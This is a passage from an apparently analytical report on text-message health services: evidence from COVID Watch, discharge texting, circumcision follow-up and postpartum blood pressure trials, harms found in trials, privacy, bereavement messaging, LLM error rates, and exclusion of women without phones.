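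COVID Watch, a service at Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, checked on patients, whereas a helpdesk depends on them to recognise a problem and write in. Twice a day, COVID Watch texted people with COVID-19 at home to ask whether they felt better, the same or worse than 12 hours earlier. If they answered "worse", it asked whether breathing was harder than usual. *Patient and clinician perspectives of a remote monitoring program for COVID-19* explains that a "yes" alerted clinicians, who were on duty at all hours and contacted the patient within an hour.

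*Comparative Effectiveness of an Automated Text Messaging Service for Monitoring COVID-19* (Delgado, Morgan and colleagues, 2021) compared 3,488 people who joined the service with 4,377 who got usual care. About 87% of those who joined replied at least once, and 14% of those who replied triggered an alert. Nurses responded after 24 minutes on average. Because the texts were automated, two to four staff could look after more than 1,000 patients at a time.

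Within 30 days, 3 people in COVID Watch and 12 under usual care had died. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the odds ratio for death was 0.32 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.72). People in COVID Watch went to emergency departments more often and about two days earlier, as we would expect if the check-ins worked. All 6 deaths outside a hospital were in the usual-care group.

However, the benefit amounts to a difference of about seven deaths. Three people in COVID Watch died, compared with about ten if they had died at the same rate as the others. They also joined an average of 1.8 days after their test, so someone who became seriously ill straight away had less chance to join and would have counted as a usual-care patient, which would exaggerate the benefit. But people in COVID Watch also had more chronic illness and lower incomes, which should have made them more likely to die.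 The study makes a benefit plausible, but I would not rely on the size of the effect.

Conditions were also unusually favourable. In a summary published by Penn LDI, the university's health policy institute, the team suggests that many patients were afraid to go to an emergency department during the pandemic. A call from a nurse could remove that fear, but it would do less for a woman in rural Kenya who wants to go to hospital and has no transport.

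Penn Medicine then tested whether better information would help. It randomised about 2,100 patients to COVID Watch alone or with a fingertip device that measures blood oxygen. Among those with confirmed infections, patients with the device averaged 29.4 of the next 30 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 29.5 for those without it. The device led to about one extra phone call per patient. Everyone in the trial got the texts, so the trial didn't measure whether COVID Watch itself saved lives.

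England tried home oxygen monitoring on a national scale. *Population-level impact of a pulse oximetry remote monitoring programme* reports no change in deaths and 12% more emergency visits and admissions after the programme began. But the data showed only 2.5% of eligible people enrolled, too few for the programme to explain much of either result.

### Texts after hospital discharge

Penn Medicine also texted people for 30 days after they left hospital to ask whether they needed help. *Evaluation of an Automated Text Message–Based Program* (Bressman, Long and colleagues, 2022) compared two primary care practices in the same building. At the practice that used the texts, the share of discharges followed by a return to hospital within 30 days fell from 19.8% to 16.5%. At the other practice, it rose from 15.3% to 19.4%. After adjustment, the odds of returning were 41% lower with the texts,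 but more than half of the 7.4-point difference between the two practices' changes came from the increase at the other practice.

*Automated Text Message-Based Program and Use of Acute Health Care Resources* (2024), a randomised trial of 4,736 patients at 30 practices, found no benefit from automated texting. Within 30 days, 23.9% of the texting group had returned to hospital, compared with 23.4% of patients who got only the usual phone call. The risk ratio was 1.02 (0.92 to 1.13).

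Almost 80% of patients answered at least one message, and 42% reported something they needed help with. *Automated text messaging program after discharge to reduce hospital revisits* reports that those who rated the service were very satisfied, but only 28% of the people who finished the programme gave a rating.

The hand-off was much slower than in COVID Watch. A patient who asked for help got a call within one business day, so a request on Friday evening might wait until Monday. *Patient Interaction Phenotypes With an Automated SMS Text Message–Based Program* (Profka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds that the software accepted only set answers such as "Yes" or "N". If a patient sent anything else, it replied that it didn't understand the response.

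An LLM could have read those messages, but this would mainly have helped 170 patients, about one in ten of those who replied, whose messages triggered an error about 41% of the time. Most people who returned to hospital had not asked for help electronically. *Understanding mHealth Engagement Among Patients With 30-Day Hospital Revisits* (Landon, Mondal and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of 496 patients in the texting group who went back. Only 37% had first used the texts or the online patient portal, and 22% had used the texts.

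On these numbers, the texts could have prevented only a small share of returns. Landon and colleagues judged 56% of the returns among text and portal users to be at least somewhat predictable from the patients' records. If the same share applied to people who texted, about 12% of all returns were both predictable and preceded by a text. Preventing half of those would have cut returns by 6%, and the trial's interval includes reductions of up to 8%. The texts may therefore have prevented a few returns, but too few for a trial of this size to detect. Staff had also told about a third of the returning patients to go to the emergency department, and some of those visits were presumably appropriate.

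Profka and colleagues noticed that very frequent texting may be a warning sign. Of the 17 patients who sent about three messages a day, nine (53%) were back in hospital within 30 days, compared with 16% of patients who replied regularly but less often. Seventeen people are too few to justify a rule, but it would take little staff time to have a nurse phone anyone who suddenly writes that much.

### Check-ins with a specific question

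A general question about needing help can bring replies about anything from a missed appointment to a heart attack. Staff can act on check-ins more easily when they know which complication to look for and when it is likely to happen.

High blood pressure after birth is well suited to texting, because a patient can send her reading as a number. *Persistent and de novo postpartum hypertension* describes a trial with 206 women whose pregnancies had caused high blood pressure. Half were given a home cuff and asked to text their readings for two weeks, and the others were given an appointment four to six days after going home. Within ten days, 92% of the texting group had at least one recorded reading, compared with 44% of the others.

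About twice as many women in the texting group had a reading, although the adjusted odds ratio was 58. The trial shows that texting gets clinicians the readings they need, but not that it prevents strokes or seizures. According to *Does remote blood pressure monitoring improve patient outcomes postpartum?*, Hirshberg and colleagues later found better outcomes among about 1,700 women in such a programme, but they used insurance claims and did not randomise anyone. A basic phone can handle the texts, so the main extra cost elsewhere would be the blood pressure cuffs.

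Circumcision programmes in southern Africa have tested check-ins on a larger scale. Circumcision lowers men's risk of getting HIV from women. Almost all the men heal without trouble, but the usual rules require them to return for examinations. *Reducing provider workload while preserving patient safety via a two-way texting intervention* estimates that one Zimbabwean programme had conducted more than 200,000 unnecessary visits.

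Feldacker, Pienaar and colleagues (2023), in *Expanding the Evidence on the Safety and Efficiency*, randomised 1,084 South African men to scheduled visits or daily texts. The texts asked about bleeding, swelling, pus, pain, redness and open wounds, and the men answered 1 for yes or 0 for no. They could also write freely to a nurse. Men in the texting group averaged 0.22 clinic visits, compared with 1.34 in the other group, not counting a final examination for everyone after two weeks.

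Staff found moderate or severe complications in 2.3% of the texting group (11 men) and 1.0% of the other group (5 men), a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers count finding more complications as a success, because clinics often miss them. In *Trust but verify*, senior clinicians who sat in on follow-up visits at six Zimbabwean sites saw complications in 1% to 8% of men, while routine records showed 0.3%.

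Texting seems mainly to have helped staff find complications sooner. At the final examination, they found one in the texting group and four in the other group. The higher total in the texting group could also mean that men healed worse without a visit. Both severe cases, which involved bleeding, were in that group, but one happened on the first day, before any scheduled visit could have prevented it.

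The trial also followed the hand-off further than most trials do. The men sent 7,111 replies to the daily question, and 559 of these reported a possible problem. Nurses recorded 649 concerns, including some described in the men's own words, and settled most of them by text. They referred men for an examination 50 times. In 32 of these cases, the man came within three days, and staff confirmed four complications. More than a third of referrals did not lead to a prompt visit, even in a closely supervised trial, though some of those men may have got better or come later.

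Both countries then introduced the texts into ordinary clinics. *Transitioning a digital health innovation from research to routine practice* reports the results from Zimbabwe, and *Strengthening evidence for text-based telehealth in post-operative care* (Feldacker, Fabens and colleagues, 2025) reports those from South Africa.

| | Replied at least once | Complications found in the texting group |
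|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwe, trial | 92.5% | 1.9% |
| Zimbabwe, routine use | 71% | 0.08% |
| South Africa, trial | 94% | 2.3% |
| South Africa, routine use | 80% | 0.60% |

If the trial's rate had held in Zimbabwe, staff would have found nearly 100 complications among the 5,084 men who chose texting, but they recorded about four. Complications are unlikely to have become more than 20 times rarer. In each country, one nurse now read the messages for all the clinics, and the South African nurse worked mostly on weekdays. The final examination in the South African trial found only one of the 11 complications, so it doesn't explain the drop there.

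In routine use in South Africa, staff still found more complications among men who texted (0.60%) than among men who came for visits (0.13%). But the men chose their own form of follow-up, and those who texted were younger and more likely to live in cities. The check-ins saved about two visits per man, so they seem well worth having. But the drop in complications found between the trial and routine use is a warning for AI services, because a hand-off can look more reliable in a trial with attentive staff than it will be once one nurse covers a whole region.

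### Handing over a crisis by text

People in a suicidal crisis are harder to hand over to care than people with wounds, and none of these check-in studies tested how to do it. Mental health trials often exclude the people most likely to need such a hand-off, as the trial of the AI therapist Therabot did.

The simplest hand-off is a text with the number of a crisis line. In the United States, people can call or text 988 at any hour, but that number is no use in Kenya. Many crisis lines elsewhere take only voice calls, some close at night, and some countries have no national line. A service that operates in several countries needs a separate list for each. Someone also has to call the numbers regularly to check that they still work and that a person without phone credit can reach them. Where there is no crisis line, the service's own nurse or a nearby hospital has to take its place.

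A service can't transfer a text conversation like a phone call, so the user has to contact a new number and explain everything again to a stranger, which is hard for someone in despair. A nurse who phones the user can stay on the line while a colleague finds help. If the phone is shared, the nurse should first check who has answered and whether the user can talk safely.

If the user can't or won't go for help, someone has to go to them, but a text doesn't show where it was sent from. The country code only shows where the SIM card was issued. An address on file may be out of date, especially for a pregnant woman who has gone to stay with relatives for the birth. The phone company can estimate the user's location from the mast their phone is using, but a health service usually needs the police or emergency services to get that information. In countries where attempting suicide is a crime, involving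 the police can also put the user at risk. It is therefore best to ask for the user's location early, while they are still replying.

Silence is usually harmless, but it can also be a sign of danger. In the South African circumcision trial, between 14% and 26% of the men didn't reply on a given day. When staff phoned 45 men who had never come for an examination, none reported any concerns. In COVID Watch, however, two of the five people who died within 60 days were among the 13% who had never replied.

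A service can't send an ambulance to everyone who misses a text, so its response has to depend on what the person said before going quiet. Adults in the South African programme got a follow-up contact after about eight days of silence, which is adequate for a healing wound but far too late for someone who has just written about suicide. In that case, a nurse should phone at once, keep trying, and then call an emergency contact if there is no answer. The circumcision trial recorded each man's address and next of kin when he joined. In a mental health service, a user may be afraid of their next of kin, so users should choose the contact themselves in advance and agree what the nurse may tell that person.

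An LLM could send the right phone number within seconds, ask where the user is and keep the conversation going until a nurse is free, which could be valuable at night. But it could also keep someone texting when they should be on the way to hospital, so the nurse needs an alert as soon as the danger appears rather than when the conversation ends.

### Which safety functions work over SMS

A fixed text telling people to seek care is the easiest safety function to automate, but it may achieve little without follow-up. *Randomized controlled study using text messages to help connect new medicaid beneficiaries* reports a trial with about 8,400 people who had just joined Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Within 120 days, 44.9% of those who got texts encouraging them to see a primary care doctor had seen one, compared with 45.2% of those who didn't get the texts.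 These people were not in an emergency, and a text about heavy bleeding might well have more effect.

The table covers this and eight other safety functions. "Only with staff" means software can start the process but a person has to complete it.

| Safety function | Does it work over SMS? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed referral text | Yes as a message, but it may not change behaviour | No increase in doctor visits in the Medicaid trial |
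| Priority queue | Only with staff | PROMPTS uses one, but its trial tested the whole service together |
| Call-back | Only with staff, and speed probably matters | Fewer deaths in COVID Watch, with calls after 24 minutes on average (not randomised); no benefit after discharge, with calls within one business day |
| Scheduled check-in | Yes for asking, but staff have to act on the answers | 74% to 86% of men replied each day in the South African trial, and clinic visits fell by 84% |
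| Opt-out | Yes, though anyone holding the phone can use it | Patients opted out of 9% of enrolments in the first discharge study |
| Identity check | Fails on shared phones | 14% of women in the Mobile WACh NEO pilot shared a phone |
| Reading distress over a conversation | Fails when based on how often people write; unproven for LLMs over SMS | Reply counts of women with and without raised depression scores overlapped heavily in the same pilot |
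| Locating a person | Fails by text alone; staff can trace people over several days if they have contact details | Staff lost touch with only one of 547 men in the South African texting group |
| Confirming arrival at care | Only with staff or clinic records | 32 of 50 referrals led to a visit within three days in the South African trial |

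## Harms found in trials and harms nobody measured

In three trials, people offered supportive messages had worse outcomes than the comparison group: more sexually transmitted infections in the UK, more self-harm in the United States and more violence by husbands in Bangladesh. All three results are open to doubt, but most other trials were too small to detect such harms or didn't measure them.

| Trial and outcome | Offered messages | Comparison group | Ratio (interval) |
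|---|---|---|---|
| UK safer-sex texts: reinfected within a year | 22.2% | 20.3% | 1.13 (0.98 to 1.31) |
| US online skills training: self-harm within 18 months | 3.9% | 3.1% | 1.29 (1.02 to 1.64) |
| Bangladeshi calls about contraception: physical violence by a partner within four months | 11% | 7% | 1.97 (1.12 to 3.46) |

The UK and Bangladeshi ratios are odds ratios, while the US ratio is a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly events happen in the two groups.

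### More infections after safer-sex texts

*Effectiveness of a behavioural intervention delivered by text messages (safetxt)* (Free, Palmer and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial of 6,248 people aged 16 to 24 who had recently had chlamydia, gonorrhoea or a similar infection. Half got automated texts for a year, starting at four a day and falling to a few a month. The texts encouraged them to tell their partners about the infection, use condoms and get tested before sex with someone new. The other half got a monthly text asking whether their address had changed.

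The interval just includes no difference, so the extra infections could be due to chance, but any benefit within it is very small. If 100,000 similar people got the texts, the best estimate is that about 1,600 more would be reinfected, with a range from 300 fewer to 4,200 more.

Laboratory tests and clinic records showed that safetxt had not reduced infections. A survey alone would have made it look like a success. In the texting group, 54% reported using a condom the first time they had sex with their newest partner, compared with 49% of the control group. The texting group also knew slightly more about infections. The gains from PROMPTS in Kenya were measured only by women's own reports, with no comparable check.

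Free and colleagues suspect that the texts may have led some people to have more partners by making them feel less ashamed. The texts avoided blame and included stories of how other people had told their partners, and users in earlier interviews said they felt less ashamed. Slightly more of the texting group had two or more partners during the year (57% compared with 55%).

That can explain only part of the difference. If those two extra people in every 100 had a 40% risk of reinfection, twice the average, they would add less than one infection per 100, but the trial found almost two extra. Partners may matter in another way, since slightly fewer of the texting group's partners went to a clinic for treatment (11.7% compared with 13.0%, which could be chance).

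Young people had helped write the texts and a pilot with 200 participants had gone well, but neither predicted this result. The suspected cause, a warm and non-judgemental tone, is also what developers usually want from an LLM that gives health advice. That tone may well be right for most subjects, but safetxt is a reason to check its effect on the illness itself.

### More self-harm after online skills training

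In *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training*, Simon, Shortreed and colleagues (2022) randomised 18,882 adults who had reported suicidal thoughts on at least half of recent days to one of three groups. The first continued with usual care, without contact from the researchers. The second was offered care management, with regular risk checks and help arranging treatment. The third was offered online videos teaching four skills, including paced breathing and mindfulness, from dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT), an established treatment for self-harm. Coaches sent messages to encourage practice and remind people who were overdue for a visit to the website. Most contact went through the health systems' patient portals, not SMS.

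Over 18 months, 206 people in the skills group harmed themselves, compared with 162 in the almost equally large usual-care group. That is roughly one more person for every 125 offered the training. Care management made no clear difference, with 172 cases.

Contact with coaches could have made people more likely to seek treatment after self-harm or admit to it, which would raise the count without any real increase in self-harm. The evidence on this is mixed. The hazard ratio for self-harm that led to death or a hospital stay, which is harder to hide, was similar at 1.34 but less certain. The ratio fell to 1.17 when the researchers also counted injuries that might have been self-harm. Neither result was significant.

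According to The Mental Elf's *Low intensity treatments for self-harm or suicidal behaviour*, the researchers suggest that the extra risk may have come from disappointment, because so little help let some patients down and left them more disheartened than before. The NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *SPOT Finds No Reduction in Suicide Risk for At-Risk Adults* (2022) reports that in both programmes, people who joined but stopped within three months had the highest risk, and people who declined had the lowest.

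People who were already getting worse may have been more likely to stop, so this pattern doesn't prove that disappointment caused the harm. If it did, a larger service would harm more people, because any large text service will have many users who try it briefly and leave. In *Population-based outreach to prevent suicidal behavior among outpatients reporting frequent suicidal ideation* (Simon and Shortreed, 2021), about 39% of those offered the skills training tried it, but only 12% were still using it after three months.

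Simon concludes that a team needs feedback as it goes and should not keep contacting someone who finds the messages unhelpful. Caring contacts may look safer because they don't set any exercises, so nobody can fall behind. A service using an LLM could ask people whether its messages were helping and stop if they weren't, which neither fixed texts nor monthly reminders can do. But it would still get no feedback from people who left without answering.

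### Violence that only a direct question revealed

*Unintended Consequences of mHealth Interactive Voice Messages Promoting Contraceptive Use* (Reiss, Andersen and colleagues, 2019) reports the Bangladeshi trial, which used automated voice calls. It recruited 972 women who had just had menstrual regulation, a procedure that is legal early in a possible pregnancy. Half got at least 11 recorded messages about contraception over four months. The calls were mainly meant to increase the use of implants and coils, but they did not.

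The researchers took more precautions than most. Before enrolling, each woman heard a sample message and said what she thought would happen if her husband or in-laws heard it. Staff advised anyone with concerns not to take part, and the calls never mentioned the procedure or the clinic. Even so, 42 women who were assigned to get calls reported that their partner had hit or otherwise physically hurt them, compared with 25 in the control group.

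Women who got the calls may have trusted the interviewers more and so disclosed more, or the result could be due to chance. Reiss and colleagues treat a p-value of 0.03 as a 1-in-33 probability that the result is due to chance, but a p-value doesn't measure that. They also tested several kinds of harm, which makes a chance finding more likely. Still, earlier differences between the groups don't explain the increase, because slightly fewer women in the calls group had reported physical violence in the year before the trial.

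The interviewers also asked an open question about whether anything good or bad had happened because of the study. Nobody mentioned violence. More women in the calls group said something good had happened (7% compared with 3%). A service that relied on satisfaction surveys would have concluded that the calls were harmless and popular.

Most trials in this field would have missed an effect on conflict or violence. Reiss and colleagues cite 11 papers on phone-based family planning trials, and eight report nothing on either. A trial of similar calls in Cambodia found no harm, but it asked about harm only through an open question. The Bangladeshi trial had no independent board monitoring for harm because its planners expected phone messages to have minimal negative effects. Safetxt had no such board either.

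### What a trial of 300 people can rule out

Suppose 300 people get texts and none of them comes to a particular harm. If the true risk were p, the chance of seeing no cases would be (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. A risk of up to 1% is therefore still compatible with a perfect record. The shortcut is called the rule of three:

highest plausible risk ≈ 3 ÷ number of people

| People who got texts, none harmed | Highest plausible risk | Possible cases among 500,000 users |
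|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12% | 60,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 5,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 500 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 50 |

MomConnect registered more than 500,000 women in 2016, so a harm that a typical trial could easily miss might affect thousands of its users a year.

The rule of three works only if somebody would have noticed every case. In Bangladesh, about 385 women in the calls group answered the open question and none reported violence, which would put the highest plausible risk at 0.8%. But answers to the direct question about violence showed a gap of about four percentage points between the groups.

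The rule also doesn't help with harms that occur without the programme, such as self-harm, because researchers then have to compare counts between two groups. At the rates in Simon and colleagues' trial, two groups of 300 people would have had about 12 cases and 9 cases. A trial would need about 8,300 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, more than even theirs had. *Brief Interventions via Electronic Health Record Messaging for Population-Based Suicide Prevention*, the study that developed the skills training, had concluded that such programmes "hold promise".

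Careful monitoring also failed to establish the harm early. Simon and Shortreed describe a safety board that met three times a year. An ethics committee had barred the use of interim data on people who refused the programmes. Those people turned out to be at low risk, so leaving them out made the programmes look more dangerous. When a warning appeared in spring 2019, programmers reran the analysis with everyone included. The result fell below the warning threshold and recruitment continued, but the final analysis found the harm.

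### When someone else reads the message

In safetxt, 14% of the texting group said someone else had read their messages. Of those, two-thirds were happy about it and 10% were unhappy. The unhappy people were about one in 70 of everyone who answered. That is a small share for texts about a curable infection, but the consequences of someone else reading the messages can be much worse when they are about HIV.

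A mother of five in Ethiopia, quoted in *Acceptability and feasibility of short message service to improve ART medication adherence*, had told only two of her children that she had HIV. She feared that "when I take my phone to charge, someone might read the messages". Patients in a South Indian trial rarely left their phones unattended on the day of the clinic's automated call, according to *The phone reminder is important*. Some hid the source of the calls, and one told people they came from the phone company. In a Tanzanian pilot, two of 25 women dropped out because the texts contained the word "medication" (*Feasibility of SMS to remind pregnant and breastfeeding women living with HIV*).

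Others worry less. In *Patient and health-care worker experiences of an HIV viral load intervention*, 58% of the patients interviewed shared a phone, but all of them said the person they shared it with knew their HIV status. Health workers were more concerned than the patients. But these patients had already agreed to get texts, and people more worried about disclosure may have declined.

Neutral wording, such as WelTel's "Mambo?", is the usual way to protect privacy. *Developing contents for a digital adherence tool* adds code words and passwords, although not every phone can lock its messages. Neutral wording is harder to maintain with an LLM. If a woman asks whether her HIV tablets are safe while she is breastfeeding, a useful answer has to mention the tablets or breastfeeding, and her question stays on the phone too.

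Timing partly makes up for this, because a quick reply usually arrives while the user is still holding the phone, whereas a scheduled text can arrive when someone else has it. A service could also give sensitive answers by USSD, which leaves no copy once the session closes, but then the user can't reread the advice.

### Baby advice after a loss

Maternity software counts the weeks from a due date, so it keeps sending advice on caring for the baby unless somebody reports a miscarriage, stillbirth or infant death. Unger, Kinuthia and John-Stewart (2017), in *Texting Condolences*, estimated that about 23,100 of MomConnect's first 700,000 users would lose a baby in its first year, not counting miscarriages and stillbirths.

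A woman can text "STOP" to end the messages, but this also ends the support. In an earlier Mobile WACh trial, most women whose baby had died wanted the messages to continue, and those who could write to the nurse wanted to keep doing so. Unger and colleagues therefore wrote a separate series for these women. The first text gives the nurse's name, offers condolences and invites the woman to come in. Later texts suggest talking to family or going for a walk, and the last offers information about family planning.

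Mobile WACh NEO built this into its software. Peng and colleagues report that women who agreed to keep receiving messages got four weeks of condolence messages with no advice on pregnancy or babies, and that 69 women joined this series. Nurses switched women to these messages when they learned of the death during the study's data collection, but a national service can't count on learning of deaths that way.

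MomConnect relies on women to report a loss. The South African Department of Health asks anyone who wants to leave to dial a code and say why, "so we can support you further". Of the women registered in 2016, roughly 7,700 opted out and gave the loss of a pregnancy or baby as the reason. At the death rate Unger and colleagues used, about 17,500 of the women would have lost a baby after birth, not counting pregnancy losses. Even allowing for women whose numbers had stopped working, many bereaved mothers probably never told the service.

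Ready-made messages about pregnancy loss became available late. Mission Motherhood (2016) added them to a widely used set of maternity messages after programmes asked for them. It recommended including them "if there is a local need", though that need probably exists everywhere.

An LLM could recognise "we lost him on Sunday" as a report of a baby's death, even in a message about something else, which a menu cannot do. But the LLM also has to be able to change the schedule of advice messages. If one program writes the replies and another sends the weekly advice, a woman could get a kind answer on Monday and a text about her baby's first smile on Thursday. A nurse should also confirm the loss, because the LLM could mistake "I think I'm losing the baby", which is an emergency, for a report of a death.

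### Advice that reassures too much

False reassurance is harder to trace because nothing visibly goes wrong. A woman with a danger sign may delay seeking care because she gets a friendly answer or a routine text saying that tiredness is normal. This can happen when the service misses an emergency, but also when a generally correct message reaches a woman whose symptom is serious.

*Risk factors for stillbirth and neonatal mortality* reports that three of the 13 women who had a stillbirth in the Mobile WACh NEO pilot had texted about worrying symptoms in the week around it. About 43% of the texts in the pilot arrived outside working hours. These figures don't show that a reply, or the wait for one, delayed anyone's care. To find out, researchers would have to ask women who reached hospital late whether a message had influenced their decision, and none of the large maternity trials reports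 asking this.

### What happened to crisis conversations

Crisis Text Line, a US non-profit whose volunteers answer people in crisis by text, shared anonymised conversations with Loris, a company it helped create. Loris used them to develop AI that helps customer service agents judge the mood of a chat, according to the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*. After public criticism in January 2022, the helpline ended the arrangement and asked Loris to delete the data. Crisis Text Line's *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* (2022) says Loris had not accessed any of it since early 2020.

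In its defence, the helpline says the data didn't identify anyone. Its chief executive, Trujillo (2025), adds in *Response From Crisis Text Line* that it made no money from the arrangement, though potential revenue had been one of the aims. Trujillo discloses having worked for an investor in Loris. Everyone who texts gets a link to the privacy policy, must accept it, and can have their data deleted by texting "DELETE".

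WIRED's *The Real Harm of Crisis Text Line's Data Sharing* argues that the important question is whether people would have kept texting if the first reply had told them their conversation would help build a customer support tool, not whether the data was anonymous. Some surely would have stopped, and people who lose trust in one helpline may avoid others, but nobody has measured how many did.

WIRED's argument on consent is stronger. A person thinking about suicide is unlikely to study a privacy policy, and someone with a basic phone can't open the link. An honest explanation of how messages will be used therefore has to fit in the text message itself. Users may reasonably expect a service to learn from their messages to serve them better, as PROMPTS did when it trained its triage software on its users' texts. Using messages to sell better customer service is a different purpose, so the service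 should ask about it separately and let people refuse without losing help.

### Which harms a language model adds

With fixed texts, a clinician can read every message before anyone receives it, but errors still happen. In Afghanistan, a fault that testing had missed sent some families several messages a day, according to *Feasibility and Acceptability of an Adapted Mobile Phone Message Program*. The fault was obvious to those families, and they reported it. An LLM writes a new answer each time and may invent a dose, a clinic's opening hours or a phone number. The user has no reason to suspect the error, and the next person who asks may get a correct answer.

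Suppose a service sends 13,000 AI-written replies a day and clinicians find no dangerous errors in a random sample of 300. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be 1%, or 130 dangerous replies a day. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the clinicians would have to read 30,000 replies without finding a dangerous error. The staff who corrected Therabot, the AI therapist, could do so only because they were reading its conversations. Newer models probably need fewer corrections, but a service's staff won't know whether theirs does unless they read some of its replies.

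Keeping replies short may introduce errors. In 2025, the French AI-testing company Giskard reported that instructing leading models to be brief made several of them less accurate, in the worst case cutting a model's score for resisting false claims by 20%. Correcting a mistaken question usually takes more words than answering it as asked. For example, a mother might ask how much water to give her two-week-old in hot weather. The right answer is to give no water and breastfeed more, but a model told to be brief might just name an amount. Giskard's questions were not about maternity care, and the models it tested are now outdated, so the size of the problem over SMS today is unknown.

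A short answer can be accurate and still leave out the warning. Suppose a woman who is seven months pregnant asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a headache. "No, take paracetamol and rest" is correct, but it doesn't mention that a headache can be a danger sign. A 119-character text can include both the advice and the warning: "If it is severe, or you have swelling or blurred vision, go to hospital now. Otherwise take paracetamol, not ibuprofen." The safest design is for clinicians to write the warnings and for software to attach them outside the LLM's length limit, so that the LLM can't cut them.

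### Compared with no service at all

People who run these services reply that doing nothing also causes harm. Trujillo reports that about two-thirds of the people who complete Crisis Text Line's optional survey have no access to professional mental health support. Most of the women who write to PROMPTS could not have asked a nurse at that moment. An LLM that is occasionally wrong may still be much better than a neighbour's guess or no answer.

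This argument is strong where people would otherwise get no support. But in safetxt and the skills-training trial, the comparison group got ordinary care and did at least as well without the extra messages. Half of the people in the skills-training trial came from mental health clinics. The case for an AI service is therefore weakest when it is added to care people already have, and strongest at night or far from a clinic, though trials have rarely tested one in those settings.

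Large services can measure harm cheaply, so what people lose by having no service is also a poor reason not to measure it. An operator could switch on AI replies for a random half of new users first, then compare deaths, hospital admissions and self-harm between the two groups using health records, without surveying anyone. At MomConnect's 2016 rate of registration, enrolling 8,300 people per group would take less than two weeks, though the outcomes would take months to appear. Records are not enough to measure violence at home, so someone would have to ask women in both groups about it directly and in private.

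## Who is left out, and who gets worse service

Some women never join a text service because they have no phone, can't read or never get an invitation. Others join but rarely write. Those who do write may get worse answers because of their language or where they live. A rough calculation for Kenya suggests that only about a quarter of women would join an ordinary SMS service, stay with it and ask it a question. Most of the rest have a phone and can read but would not enrol.

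### Phones, coverage and literacy

GSMA's *The Mobile Gender Gap Report 2026* gives the latest figures on women's phone use. GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, modelled them from more than 16,000 interviews in 14 countries.

| Women aged 18 and over, 2025 | Own a phone | Use mobile internet | Number without a phone | Number not using mobile internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All low- and middle-income countries | 84% | 65% | 383 million | 808 million |
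| Sub-Saharan Africa | 72% | 35% | 98 million | 226 million |
| South Asia | 76% | 51% | 160 million | 330 million |

In sub-Saharan Africa, twice as many women own a phone as use mobile internet, so a service that moves from SMS to WhatsApp would lose about half the women it could reach by SMS. Only 34% of women there own a smartphone, according to *Smartphone gap keeps African women offline* (Malinga, 2026). The share of women using mobile internet has risen from 23% in 2017, but the population grew so fast that the number who don't use it also rose, by 15 million.

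Lack of network coverage explains little of this exclusion. According to GSMA's *The Mobile Economy Africa* (2026), 9% of Africans live outside mobile internet coverage, while 63% have coverage but don't use mobile internet. The main obstacle people report is the price of a handset, followed by a lack of literacy and digital skills, according to GSMA's *810 million women still not using mobile internet* (2026). The gap between women and men tends to be two to three times wider in the countryside than in towns.

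Phone and internet access varies widely within a country, which national averages don't show. In Kenya, 94% of households had a phone in 2022, but only 78% of women aged 15 to 49 owned one, according to the Communications Authority of Kenya's *Analytical Report on ICT based on 2022 KDHS* (2024). Among rural women, 70% owned a phone and 28% a smartphone, compared with 89% and 65% of urban women. A later survey found that 65% of people in Nairobi used the internet, compared with 9% in West Pokot, in the north-west (allAfrica's *Over Half of Kenyans Own a Mobile Phone* (2025)).

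The Kenya National Bureau of Statistics' *Kenya Demographic and Health Survey 2022* found that 91% of women in Kenya are literate. But surveys in this series count a woman as literate if she can read even part of a simple sentence, which is much easier than following a text about danger signs in newborns.

Some people who own a phone share it with others. In a small survey of women in Punjab, India, who had recently given birth, 53 of 102 shared their phone, typically with a mother-in-law or sister-in-law (*Access to and Use of Mobile Phone by Postpartum, Married Women*). At clinics in north-west Ethiopia, 30% of pregnant women who owned a phone shared it (*Mobile Phone Access and Willingness Among Mothers*).

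Much less information is available on disability. The Communications Authority of Kenya reports that disabled people, older people and those with little schooling are more likely to be excluded, but its household data can't show how many of them can use a text service themselves. In 2022, 85% of households with a member who had difficulty seeing used a phone for payments, compared with about 92% of all households. Someone else may have been reading the screen in many of those homes.

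### How trials filter people

To enter the PROMPTS trial in Kenya, a woman had to come to an antenatal clinic, have access to a phone, and be at least 15 years old and 16 weeks pregnant. A woman who couldn't read could take part, but the service offered her little. Vatsa and colleagues note that it sent only text, in English or Swahili, with no audio for women with poor literacy or eyesight.

The clinic requirement excludes fewer women than we might expect, because 98% of Kenyan women who had recently given birth had seen a skilled provider during pregnancy. But only 29% had made their first visit in the first three months, so a service that recruits at clinics misses most women in early pregnancy, when many miscarriages happen.

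The choice of clinics narrowed the sample more. Of the 40 facilities in the trial, 35 were hospitals, and all were in counties where Jacaranda Health, which runs PROMPTS, planned to expand. None was in Mandera, Tana River, Turkana, Wajir or Samburu, the five counties where 45% to 50% of births take place at home. Women there probably have the most to gain from earlier care, but also the longest journeys to reach it, so the trial provides little evidence about whether texts would help them.

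Peng and colleagues analysed 2,470 women in Mobile WACh NEO, and all but 11 could read and write texts without help. Eleven women are far too few to show how the service works for someone who needs a relative to read to her.

Randomisation doesn't correct for any of this, because it makes the two groups in a trial similar to each other, not to women who never entered the trial. Phone owners already differ from other women in the outcomes these services try to change. Using Rwandan survey data, *Access to mobile phone, socio-economic equity and maternal and child healthcare utilization* found that 56% of women with a phone had at least four antenatal visits, compared with 41% of women without one. Differences in wealth, education and other background factors explained only part of the gap. *Does women's mobile phone ownership matter for health?* found a similar pattern across 15 countries,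 with phone owners also more likely to have a skilled attendant at the birth and to get their children vaccinated.

Suppose a text service in Rwanda raised the share of phone owners with four visits by five percentage points. About 43% of the women in those data owned a phone, so the share among all women would rise by about two points. The gap between owners and other women would grow from 15 points to 20. A trial that recruited only phone owners would correctly measure a five-point gain, but a health ministry that applied this figure nationwide would overestimate the benefit by more than a factor of two and miss the wider gap.

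### Who joins and who writes

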